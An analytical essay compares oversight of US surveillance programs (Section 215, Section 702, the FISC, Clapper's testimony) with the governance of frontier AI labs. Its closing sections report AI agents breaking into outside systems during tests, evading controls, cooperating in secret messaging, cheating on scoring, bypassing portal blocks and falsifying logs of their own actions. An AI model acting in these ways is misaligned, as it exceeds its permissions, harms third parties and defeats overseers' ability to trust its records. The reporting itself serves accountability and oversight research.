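The board might have examined the program sooner, but all its seats were empty from January 2008 until August 2012, and its chairman took office only days before Snowden's first disclosure. Its advice also took time to have any effect. A year after the report, the government had still not ended the bulk collection (Kayyali, 2015).

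In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorized the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. The judges said that if everyone's records counted as relevant to an investigation, the relevance requirement set no real limit. They did not decide whether the program was constitutional. The next month Congress passed a law that ended the program and left the records with the phone companies.

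In a second ruling, in 2020, an appeals court in California reviewed the government's best example of the program's success, the conviction of Basaaly Moalin. Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver, had helped send several thousand dollars to al-Shabaab, a militant group in Somalia. The court upheld his conviction but found that the collection had been illegal and might well have been unconstitutional. The judges also read the classified evidence and said it did not support the impression officials had given the public of the program's importance to the case.

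### Clapper's answer

Less than three months before Snowden's disclosure, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, in effect denied that the phone program existed. At a public hearing on March 12, 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked him whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans". Clapper replied, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly," according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Clapper “Lie,” and the Senate Intelligence Committee*. The NSA was receiving such data every day under a court order.

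Clapper's explanation changed over the following weeks. He first stood by his answer, saying he had meant that the NSA does not "voyeuristically pore through" citizens' emails, as TheBlaze's *Flashback Intel Chief Told Senate in March the NSA Does Not Wittingly* (2013) reported. He then said he had answered in the "most truthful, or least untruthful manner", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Intelligence Lies Just Keep Coming* (2013). Finally, in a letter to the Senate committee's chairman, Dianne Feinstein, Clapper (2013) apologized for a "clearly erroneous" response and wrote that he had been thinking about the content of communications and "simply didn't think of Section 215".

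Clapper's claim that he gave the least untruthful answer is hard to reconcile with his claim that he had forgotten the program. Wyden had also sent the question to Clapper's office a day ahead. But Litt (2014), the intelligence director's chief lawyer, insisted in *Letter published January 3, 2014 in the New York Times* that Clapper had not seen it. He argued that lying would have made no sense because everyone on the committee already knew about the program.

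Whatever Clapper was thinking at the hearing, his office soon knew his answer was wrong. Within days, Litt told one of Wyden's aides so, but said Clapper could not correct it publicly because the program was classified. So the false answer stood until Snowden's leak. At the hearing, Clapper could have offered to answer in the closed session that followed, though refusing to answer in public would have been a strong hint. The committee also knew the truth but kept quiet. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the committee could have warned the public of errors in the hearing's record without revealing the secret.

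Nobody prosecuted Clapper, and he stayed in his post until January 2017.

### What the government told the surveillance court

Clapper's answer misled the public, but the senators knew it was false. The judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court did not have that advantage, because they relied on the government's own descriptions of the programs they were approving. In the court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 3, 2011, Judge John Bates complained of "the third instance in less than three years" in which the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major program.

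The earliest of the three involved phone records. The government had repeatedly assured the court that analysts searched only for numbers with a suspected link to terrorism. In early 2009 it admitted that the NSA had routinely broken this rule. On one alert list, only about 2,000 of nearly 18,000 numbers had met the standard. The court concluded that the rule, the main protection for ordinary people's records, had "never functioned effectively".

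The government later reported a similar failure in a program that collected records of internet communications. Almost every record the program produced included some data the court had not authorized. The NSA discovered this only through a full review in 2009, about five years after the court began overseeing the program.

The disclosure that prompted Bates's complaint concerned "upstream" collection, in which the NSA intercepts internet traffic as it passes through the network. The judges had thought the agency was picking out individual messages to, from or about its targets. In May 2011 the government told them that it was sometimes taking whole bundles of messages, some unrelated to any target. The practice began before the court first approved the program in 2008. Bates ruled that the NSA's rules for handling these bundles violated both the surveillance law and the Fourth Amendment,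 which bars unreasonable searches.

However, Bates approved most of what the government wanted, and upstream collection was only about 9 percent of the internet communications the NSA acquired under Section 702. Lawfare notes that he credited the government with reporting the error itself. The NSA rewrote its rules within weeks, the court accepted them, and the agency later purged data from the earlier collection. Oversight did correct the agency, but only after the government told the judges about a problem they had no practical way to discover themselves.

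### The CIA's search of Senate files

Congress has its own investigators, but the CIA interfered with them in 2014. The Senate Intelligence Committee was examining the agency's detention and harsh interrogation of terrorism suspects after 2001. The CIA made the committee's staff read its documents at a CIA site in Virginia, on a computer network with a section set aside for them. There they found an internal CIA review that, according to Feinstein, supported criticisms the agency was officially disputing. CIA officials believed the staff should not have had the review and searched the staff's section of the network.

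Feinstein said in March that the agency may have violated the Constitution. John Brennan, the CIA's director, dismissed the idea that the agency had hacked into the committee's computers as "beyond the scope of reason". In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the staff's files, and that three of them had shown a "lack of candor" when questioned. The agency had also read some of the staff's emails and used inaccurate information when it asked the Justice Department to investigate the Senate staff.

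Brennan apologized to the committee's leaders. A board he appointed then recommended no punishment for the five employees, because the two sides had never clearly agreed on who could search what. That may be fair to the employees, but it is less reassuring as a rule for oversight, since the agency under investigation controlled the computers, the documents and the disciplinary process. The committee still finished its work, and the summary it published that December accused the CIA of giving Congress and the White House inaccurate information about the interrogations. The CIA admitted mistakes but denied that it had tried to mislead.

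### How much this record still counts

The record from the 1960s is weak evidence that a modern agency would set out to destroy a political leader. The officials who ran COINTELPRO left government long ago, and today's agencies have lawyers, inspectors general and compliance staff that Hoover's FBI lacked. Nothing in the documents on the phone program resembles the campaign against King. The NSA's inspector general told the Senate in 2013 that he knew of 12 cases in ten years in which employees had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems, several of them to spy on a partner or former partner. These abuses were serious, but the employees were not carrying out agency policy.

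The agencies also have a reasonable defense of Section 215. More than a dozen FISC judges approved the phone program over seven years, whereas Hoover had acted without a court. The intelligence committees knew about the program, and the government prepared classified reports on it in 2009 and 2011 for members of Congress deciding whether to renew the law. The government also reported the worst violations of the court's rules to the judges.

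Each of these checks was weaker than it sounds. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court first explained why Section 215 allowed the program in its *BR 13-109 Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013), issued after Snowden's disclosure and seven years after the court first approved the program. In 2011 the House Intelligence Committee offered briefings to the rest of the House, which had many new members, instead of passing on the classified report. Members who knew about the program could not ask voters what they thought of it.

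The reports to the judges covered whether the NSA was following the court's rules, not whether the program was lawful. An ordinary court considered that question only after the leak, when people could show that the government had collected their records, and the government lost. This is the more worrying precedent for a classified AGI project. Its overseers might catch many rule violations while a mistaken or self-serving reading of the law goes unchallenged for years because nobody outside knows about it.

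The older cases still show how a program spreads. Mail opening, CHAOS and MINARET all started with a foreign threat and grew to include Americans who posed none. The phone program similarly grew from seeking terrorists' contacts to storing records of nearly everyone's calls. In each case it was easier to collect more than to decide what to leave out. But someone still had to open each letter and read each report, a practical limit that Dean Ball expects AI to remove.

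Private ownership did not protect customers from these programs either. Three telegraph companies gave customers' messages to the government for decades, and no phone company challenged a Section 215 order in the FISC before Snowden's disclosure. Companies could refuse, at least when the government had no court order. Qwest, a regional phone company, refused to give the NSA its customers' call records after the 2001 attacks because its lawyers doubted that the request was legal. Its larger rivals reportedly agreed to help, and the public did not find out until 2006.

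## Whether surveillance reform worked under Section 702

Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records two years after Snowden exposed it. It kept Section 702, the 2008 law behind the other large program he revealed, and has tried several times to correct how the agencies use it. Overseers of a secret AGI project would likewise have to fix the project's faults while it kept running.

### How the program works

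Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence ask the FISC to approve a certification. It lists the kinds of foreign intelligence they want, such as information about terrorism or foreign governments, and comes with rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' data and searching the stored messages. The judges check the rules against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and their approval lasts up to a year. Analysts choose individual targets without the court's approval, but may choose only foreigners who they reasonably believe are abroad and likely to have information of a listed kind. The government then orders American phone and internet companies to hand over the targets' communications. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), estimated that there were 349,823 targets in 2025,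 up from 268,590 two years earlier.

The agencies may not target Americans under Section 702, but when a target emails an American, they also get the American's side of the conversation. Officials call this incidental collection, and three federal appeals courts have held that it needs no warrant. The main dispute is over US-person queries, in which an FBI agent searches the stored messages for an American's name, phone number or email address and can read whatever comes up. The agent needs a specific factual reason to expect the search to find foreign intelligence, but not a warrant.

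Some of these searches protect the people being searched for, such as the victims of foreign hackers. The FBI also receives only the part of the collection that comes from targets relevant to its open national security investigations, which were about 3 percent of all targets in 2025.

### What the FBI searched for

The FISC's opinions contain the best evidence of misuse. In 2018 Judge James Boasberg described how the FBI, against its lawyers' advice, had searched for more than 70,000 identifiers, such as phone numbers, linked to people with access to its buildings and computers. Earlier that year Congress had required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches in ordinary criminal cases. The FBI never obtained one, although later reviews found cases that required one.

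The most famous figure comes from a FISC opinion of April 2022, which the government released in May 2023. The opinion reports more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of "raw FISA-acquired information" (quoted in Lawfare's *FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained*). News accounts often misdescribe this figure. *Unsealed Surveillance Court Document Reveals 702 Misuse* (McBrien, 2023) treated every search as a misuse of the Section 702 database, but raw FISA information also includes messages from wiretaps that the FISC approved individually. Fox News dated all the searches to 2021, perhaps because the court was reviewing that year's certifications. FBI officials said the violations came before corrections that began in the summer of 2021, and the searches connected with known events date from 2020 and early 2021. Most of the searches therefore probably took place between early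 2020 and mid-2021, though the published text does not divide the total by year.

The FBI had searched for 133 people arrested during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, for suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and for crime victims. One analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate, on the theory that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had strong enough links to foreign activity to justify a search.

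Nothing in the released opinion suggests that the FBI used the results to ruin anyone, as it had tried to ruin King. Many agents had misunderstood the standard, and the FBI's software searched Section 702 data by default. But Huston had warned that surveillance would spread to people like protesters and political donors, and this time it did so without an order from an FBI director like Hoover or a president like Nixon. The FISC still renewed the program, but warned that it might sharply limit how many people at the FBI could see the data if the violations continued.

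### The new rules and the falling counts

Beginning in 2021, the FBI changed its software so that agents had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search. It also required lawyers to approve large batches of searches. In April 2024, Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which put many of these changes into law and added more. FBI agents must now write down a justification and get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before each US-person query. The Justice Department must audit each of these queries within 180 days. The law bars searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions, and sets penalties for careless agents and their supervisors.

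The same law also widened the program by allowing collection about international drug trafficking and expanding the range of companies that the government could compel to help. A proposal to require a warrant for US-person queries failed in the House on a 212–212 tie, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026).

Official counts of the FBI's US-person queries then fell steeply. The 2022 figure comes from a government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, and the rest come from ODNI.

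| Year ending November 30 | FBI US-person queries |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The table counts unique search terms, so an agent who searches for the same email address ten times adds one to the total, and a person with ten addresses and phone numbers could add ten. If one term in a batch of 50 belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50. Older articles give much higher figures, such as nearly 3.4 million for 2021, partly because the FBI had not yet removed duplicates. The table uses a consistent method and shows a 94 percent drop in three years, though this does not account for searches that the FBI did not record.

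Agents also seem to have followed the rules more often. In *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) found that 98.5 percent of the FBI's US-person queries complied with the rules between April and November 2024. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in October 2025 that the FBI no longer appeared to be running improper searches on the scale of a few years before. The FISC had also noted improvement in March 2025.

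Part of the fall may reflect agents' reluctance rather than better judgment. Officials told the board's staff that agents were tired of audits and afraid that a mistake would damage their careers, and the staff worried that the FBI might miss threats as a result. They reported that US-person queries had helped prevent several threats to life and to critical infrastructure since 2023, but the details are classified. The board had too few members to vote on the staff's findings.

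Two other counts rose. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used 7,724 US-person search terms in 2025, about twice as many as in 2023. The FBI's "sensitive" queries, which concern politicians, journalists, religious figures and similar people or their organizations, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. Senator Wyden sees this increase as evidence that the Trump administration is abusing the program, and he told colleagues in a letter that the FBI had refused to explain it (Wyden, 2026). The increase could also have a legitimate cause, such as a foreign hacking campaign against politicians. The annual count does not show which explanation is correct, and the officials who know the reason have not disclosed it.

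### Searches outside the count

The larger reason to doubt the official figures is that the FBI did not record some searches as queries. Its "participants filter" let an agent open a foreign target's messages and show only those involving one American. The agent could then read much of what a search for that American would have found, but the FBI did not apply the rules on queries to the filter.

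Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that favors a warrant requirement, acknowledged to Congress in January 2026 that the known rate of violations had fallen. But she explained that agents using one search method had not obtained a lawyer's approval or recorded their reasons, and that nobody had audited those searches (Goitein, 2026). The official total therefore left out these searches, and the 98.5 percent compliance rate cannot show how many were improper.

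According to the Brennan Center, the Justice Department shut down the first filter, but the FBI kept using a similar one, apparently with the department's approval. On March 17, 2026, the FISC renewed the program's certification for another year but reportedly objected to such tools. The New York Times revealed the ruling on April 9. Citing that report, the Daily Caller News Foundation wrote that the judge had barred the FBI, the CIA and the NSA from using filters to pick out the communications of particular people in contact with foreigners. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, WIRED reported that the filters let analysts pull up Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires.

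The ruling was still secret in late November. Wyden, who has read it, wrote that it describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had asked the administration to release it within 15 days so that senators could use it in the debate over renewing the law. Demand Progress criticized the administration in *Trump Admin Misses Friday Deadline to Declassify Alarming FISA Court Opinion* (2026) for missing that deadline in May. The administration reportedly also missed a September 13 deadline, which Congress had set in the 2024 law to keep significant FISC rulings from staying secret indefinitely.

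Nobody has published an estimate of how many filtered searches took place, so searches may actually have fallen by much less than 94 percent. Agents may have used filters to avoid the new paperwork, or simply because the software offered them. The steep fall before the 2024 law is easier to believe, since the FBI had just stopped its software from searching the data automatically. The reported fall after the law is less certain, because the new paperwork meant that an unrecorded search saved an agent much more work than before.

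### Hasbajrami and the missing warrant

If warrants were required, a judge would have to approve each search beforehand, instead of an audit reviewing it afterward. An ordinary federal court has held that the Constitution requires a warrant, in the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a legal permanent resident in Brooklyn. He was arrested in 2011 on his way to join militants in Pakistan, and he pleaded guilty. The government did not tell him until 2014 that some of its evidence came from Section 702. An appeals court decided in 2019 that collecting his messages with foreign targets had been lawful, but that searching them later raised a separate constitutional question.

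In a ruling unsealed in January 2025, Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall held that the government needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for an American's communications, even if it collected them lawfully (Congressional Research Service, *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*). She still let the evidence against Hasbajrami stand because she found that the agents had acted in good faith. Her ruling also does not bind the FISC, which approved the next certification two months later without requiring warrants.

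Intelligence officials argue that warrants would slow urgent investigations and are unnecessary for information the government already holds. Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's chief lawyer, told Congress in January 2026 that it should not demand a second approval in matters as important as terrorism and espionage. An agent checking a vague tip or trying to warn a victim also may not have enough evidence to persuade a judge. Wyden's bill would make an exception for emergencies. Wyden wrote that in all his years on the intelligence committee he had not heard a convincing security argument against requiring warrants.

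### How the law lapsed

Congress wrote an expiry date into Section 702 so that it would have to reconsider the program every few years. The 2024 law set the latest date at April 20, 2026. Reason's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026) reports that President Trump now wanted an 18-month renewal with no changes, although he had posted "KILL FISA" in 2024, claiming that officials had used it illegally against him. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, had voted for the warrant requirement in 2024 but now also supported renewal without it.

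In mid-April the House rejected both a five-year and an 18-month extension of Section 702, and Congress passed a 10-day extension instead. On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 to extend the program for three years. Under that bill, the FBI would need approval from lawyers, but not a warrant, for targeted searches for Americans' information, and misuse could bring up to five years in prison. The bill also included an unrelated ban on a digital dollar, which the Senate's Republican leader had already called unacceptable (KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026)).

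Another temporary extension moved the deadline to June 12. Many Democrats then turned against renewal because Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting intelligence director. On June 5 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House bill. On June 11 the House defeated a further extension by 218 to 198, and the law lapsed the next day.

Collection continued anyway. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the law's transition clause keeps existing court approvals and orders to companies in force until they expire. The March certification runs until March 17, 2027. Some phone companies had warned that they might stop cooperating after a lapse, but the FISC can still order them to comply and hold them in contempt if they refuse. Clayton, now intelligence director, testified in November that the number of foreign communications collected had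 not fallen substantially.

The stakes will be much higher in March. Without a new law, the government would generally have to go back to getting a separate FISC order for each target under the 1978 law. In 2025 it had 606 targets under such orders, compared with almost 350,000 under Section 702. In June, Cotton and Senator Chuck Grassley urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. The president might then try to continue some of the surveillance on his own authority, as Bush did after 2001.

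In November, Clayton joined the attorney general and the CIA director in asking Congress to restore the law quickly. Supporters wanted to add it to the annual defense bill before the new Democratic majorities took their seats. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of the program, expected the next Congress to write a "very different" law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) criticized the plan to use the defense bill, and a coalition of 27 groups objected that it would deny members a separate vote on warrants. Congress had not restored the law by December 4, when *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) appeared, and there was no record of a December vote on adding it to the defense bill.

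### Audits, judges and expiry dates

The Section 702 reforms made the FBI more careful with the searches that auditors could see. This benefited the people it would otherwise have searched for, and it is a reason not to assume that the agencies are beyond correction. But the filters then exposed a gap in the audits. They produced the same results as queries but did not count as queries, and the auditors had no records of their use. An AGI project would need to log every use of its models automatically, including use by its own leaders, and let auditors decide what counts as a use.

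The FISC has been tougher than its reputation suggests. In 2016 the government admitted that NSA analysts had searched for Americans in data that the rules put off limits. The court delayed its approval, and in 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, the riskiest part of the collection. In February 2025 the FISC also refused a certification for drug trafficking until the agencies tightened their rules on Americans' data. But the court has never shut down the program or ended the FBI's access. Each year it has had to choose between approving a flawed program with corrections and stopping a major source of intelligence. In 2025, 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing used Section 702 information from the NSA. Judges overseeing an AGI project would find it even harder to stop the work if they believed China was close behind.

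The expiry date gave critics their best opportunity. Officials who wanted the program renewed had to defend it in public, and Congress used the 2024 deadline to impose rules that the FBI might otherwise have dropped. The deadline two years later was less effective, because the administration kept the most important ruling secret during the debate and the transition clause postponed most of the consequences of a lapse. An expiry date would constrain an AGI project less than it constrains surveillance. When the certification runs out, the NSA must stop collecting new messages under it, but a trained model would still exist after the law authorizing an AGI project expired. Congress would have to decide beforehand who must lock up or delete the weights, and who could check that this was done.

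## How lab leaders have governed themselves and reported their failures

Congress and the FISC have a legal right to ask an agency what it has done, though they do not always get a true answer. The leaders of a frontier lab answer mainly to a board of directors. The best evidence of how much a board can do comes from OpenAI, whose directors tried to remove their chief executive in November 2023.

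### Five days without Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman. The four were chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave the staff and the public no examples. They had the legal power to dismiss him. A nonprofit controlled the company, its directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

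Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever changed his mind and signed it. Many employees were loyal to Altman, but many also stood to lose money, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors risked losing most of the staff if they stuck to their decision, so they brought Altman back, and three of the four left the board.

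Toner publicly explained the decision six months later. She said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, had not told it that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had let the directors learn of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. By then the new board had hired a law firm to review the affair, but OpenAI has published only a summary, so outsiders cannot compare Toner's account with the full review. According to the summary, the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust rather than worries about product safety, and Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

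Here the employees overturned the decision of the only body that could remove the lab's leader, although defenders of private labs count employees among the checks on leaders. An agency's staff would find this much harder, because they could not threaten to continue the agency's work at another employer, as the lab's employees did with Microsoft. The legal power to remove a leader has not always been enough in government either. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years, partly because presidents feared what he had in his files.

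### What employees could say after they left

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's approach to safety, refused and expected to give up most of his family's wealth. Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision allowing it to. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and carried his signature, though he may not have read them closely. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

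Anthropic had put similar clauses in some severance agreements. One of its founders acknowledged this in July 2024, after a critic raised it on an internet forum, and said the company was removing the clauses and would not enforce them against people with safety concerns.

The agencies place lifelong restrictions on what former employees can publish. CIA officers must submit anything they write about their work for review before publication. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former officer's earnings from a book, even though the government did not argue in the case that the book contained secrets. But reviewers are supposed to remove only classified information, and OpenAI's agreement forbade former employees to criticize the company at all.

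Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in the same month as the Vox report. They had led a team studying how to control AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and unnamed sources told Fortune that the team never received its share. OpenAI then disbanded the team. If the sources are right, OpenAI broke a public promise about safety research, and outsiders learned of it only because people left and talked.

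### The restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI's board proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the company. The business would become a public benefit corporation, which can pursue a social mission alongside profit, and the nonprofit would become a rich charity. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, examined the plan, and in May 2025 the board agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

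OpenAI completed the new structure that October, after two elected state officials had done more to protect the nonprofit's control than its own directors had. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, had a stake worth about $130 billion at the time, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). The new structure removed the caps on investors' returns. A foundation committee can halt the release of a model it considers unsafe, and on safety questions the directors must consider only the mission. But almost the same people, including Altman, sat on the foundation's and the company's boards at the start.

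Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman of stealing a charity. In May 2026 an advisory jury decided in under two hours that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed those claims. The decision did not settle whether OpenAI had acted lawfully, as The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains. Musk said he would appeal, and SFist reported that an antitrust part of the case remained unresolved.

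The trial was more useful for the testimony it produced. Musk's lawyers confronted Altman with statements by former colleagues, including Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer. She had described him as saying "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. Altman replied that he had not seen the testimony. OpenAI's lawyers presented evidence that Musk had agreed in 2018 that the lab probably needed a for-profit arm. Musk missed the closing arguments while on a trip to China with President Trump, although the judge had told him to remain available.

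### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Nobody has tested the other labs' arrangements as severely. A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, so that a single company would not control powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing to one.

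Google and Meta have not always been open about their models. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking an international commitment to transparency. In April 2025, Meta promoted its Llama 4 models with a high score on a popular public ranking, but the score came from a specially tuned version that Meta did not release. The ranking's operators said Meta should have made this clearer.

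xAI offers the plainest example of a lab bending a model toward its owner's interests. In February 2025 users found that its chatbot, Grok, had instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and the company removed the instruction. xAI had also been founded as a public benefit corporation, but gave up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. CNBC revealed the change more than a year later.

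### When the labs' agents broke into other systems

In 2026, AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own) from two labs broke into computers outside their companies. Nobody at the labs had told them to attack these systems. The table gives American dates for the first two incidents and Australian dates for the third.

| Incident | Breach | Company learned of it | Company told those affected | Public learned of it |
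|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 16, from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic and three organizations | April onward | July 24 | July 27, but one was still out of reach days later | July 30 |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | June 19 (June 18 in the United States) | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24, from the prime minister |

In its technical report on the incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, OpenAI acknowledges that it had several earlier signs of trouble. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 the company discovered that agents had taken over an internal system. It took the system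 offline, repaired it and resumed hacking tests on July 7, before the leaders in charge of incident response understood that the agents were cooperating. Agents got out again on July 8.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Four days later, OpenAI connected its models to it, and told Hugging Face that day and the public the next. OpenAI acted promptly once it understood what had happened, but it had taken almost two months to understand the first signs. It believes the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

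OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that the company stopped its hacking tests on July 23 and found all three breaches the next day. A testing contractor had mistakenly left an internet connection open, though the models had been told there was none. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything and might never have discovered the breaches without its disclosure. But Anthropic had also failed to notice the earliest breach for about three months.

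Anthropic called the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of alignment. That description is fair for the model that stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after judging that it was probably inside a real company's systems. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) adds that Opus 4.7 wrongly decided in two of its four runs that the company was part of the exercise.

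OpenAI handled the Australian case worst. It had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine, and the agent got past blocks on a Medicare statistics portal and read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12. OpenAI told the government at least 29 days later, about 12 weeks after the breach, in an email to a mailbox for tips from the public.

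OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It was reasonable to check before accusing anyone or making a public announcement, but a short private warning would have let the agency protect the portal in the meantime. On September 16 OpenAI published a framework for reporting such incidents, with six examples. The Medicare case did not appear to be among them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The framework puts incidents affecting other organizations on a slower track, for security reasons. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said Altman had admitted to him that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

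Less is known about Meta and Google. Meta reported a smaller case of rogue agents, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The evidence on Google comes from a May report by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents at major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped from test environments, and some tried to hide what they had done. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR internal models and private information for the report. xAI did not.

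### How far outsiders could check

OpenAI let three researchers from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face breach. Their 91-page report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), contains much that OpenAI had not told the public. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how a test was scored so that they could cheat on it, whereas early reports had described them as trying to steal the answers. The researchers also found that some agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions, a problem for anyone who relies on those records for oversight.

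OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. The researchers had six days in its offices over three visits, and could study only the period from June 26 to July 13. The scope excluded OpenAI's response to the breach and the agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told the newspaper that the inquiry had covered "arguably not even the most important parts". OpenAI could also redact anything that was not public. METR was free to tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and said it had not, apart from the cuts marked in the text.

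METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It admitted that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage other labs from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced their choices during editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. An inspector general does not need an invitation from the agency, although the CIA's treatment of the Senate's investigators shows that a legal right to investigate does not guarantee cooperation.

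In a second exercise, METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, with deeper access but less freedom to publish. They wrote a 61-page report for the company and only a broad summary for the public. OpenAI could redact the summary, and this time the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests some labs' models by agreement, but it has no legal power to demand a company's records after an accident.

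### What state law requires

California and New York have passed laws that make some of these voluntary practices mandatory. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The law protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

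The Medicare breach would probably not have triggered California's rule, which mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. One clause covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the law exempts tests designed to bring out such behavior. Lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face case fits. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, told the newspaper that he could not be sure the breach was unprecedented, because companies still report such incidents voluntarily. He supports federal bills that would create independent oversight.

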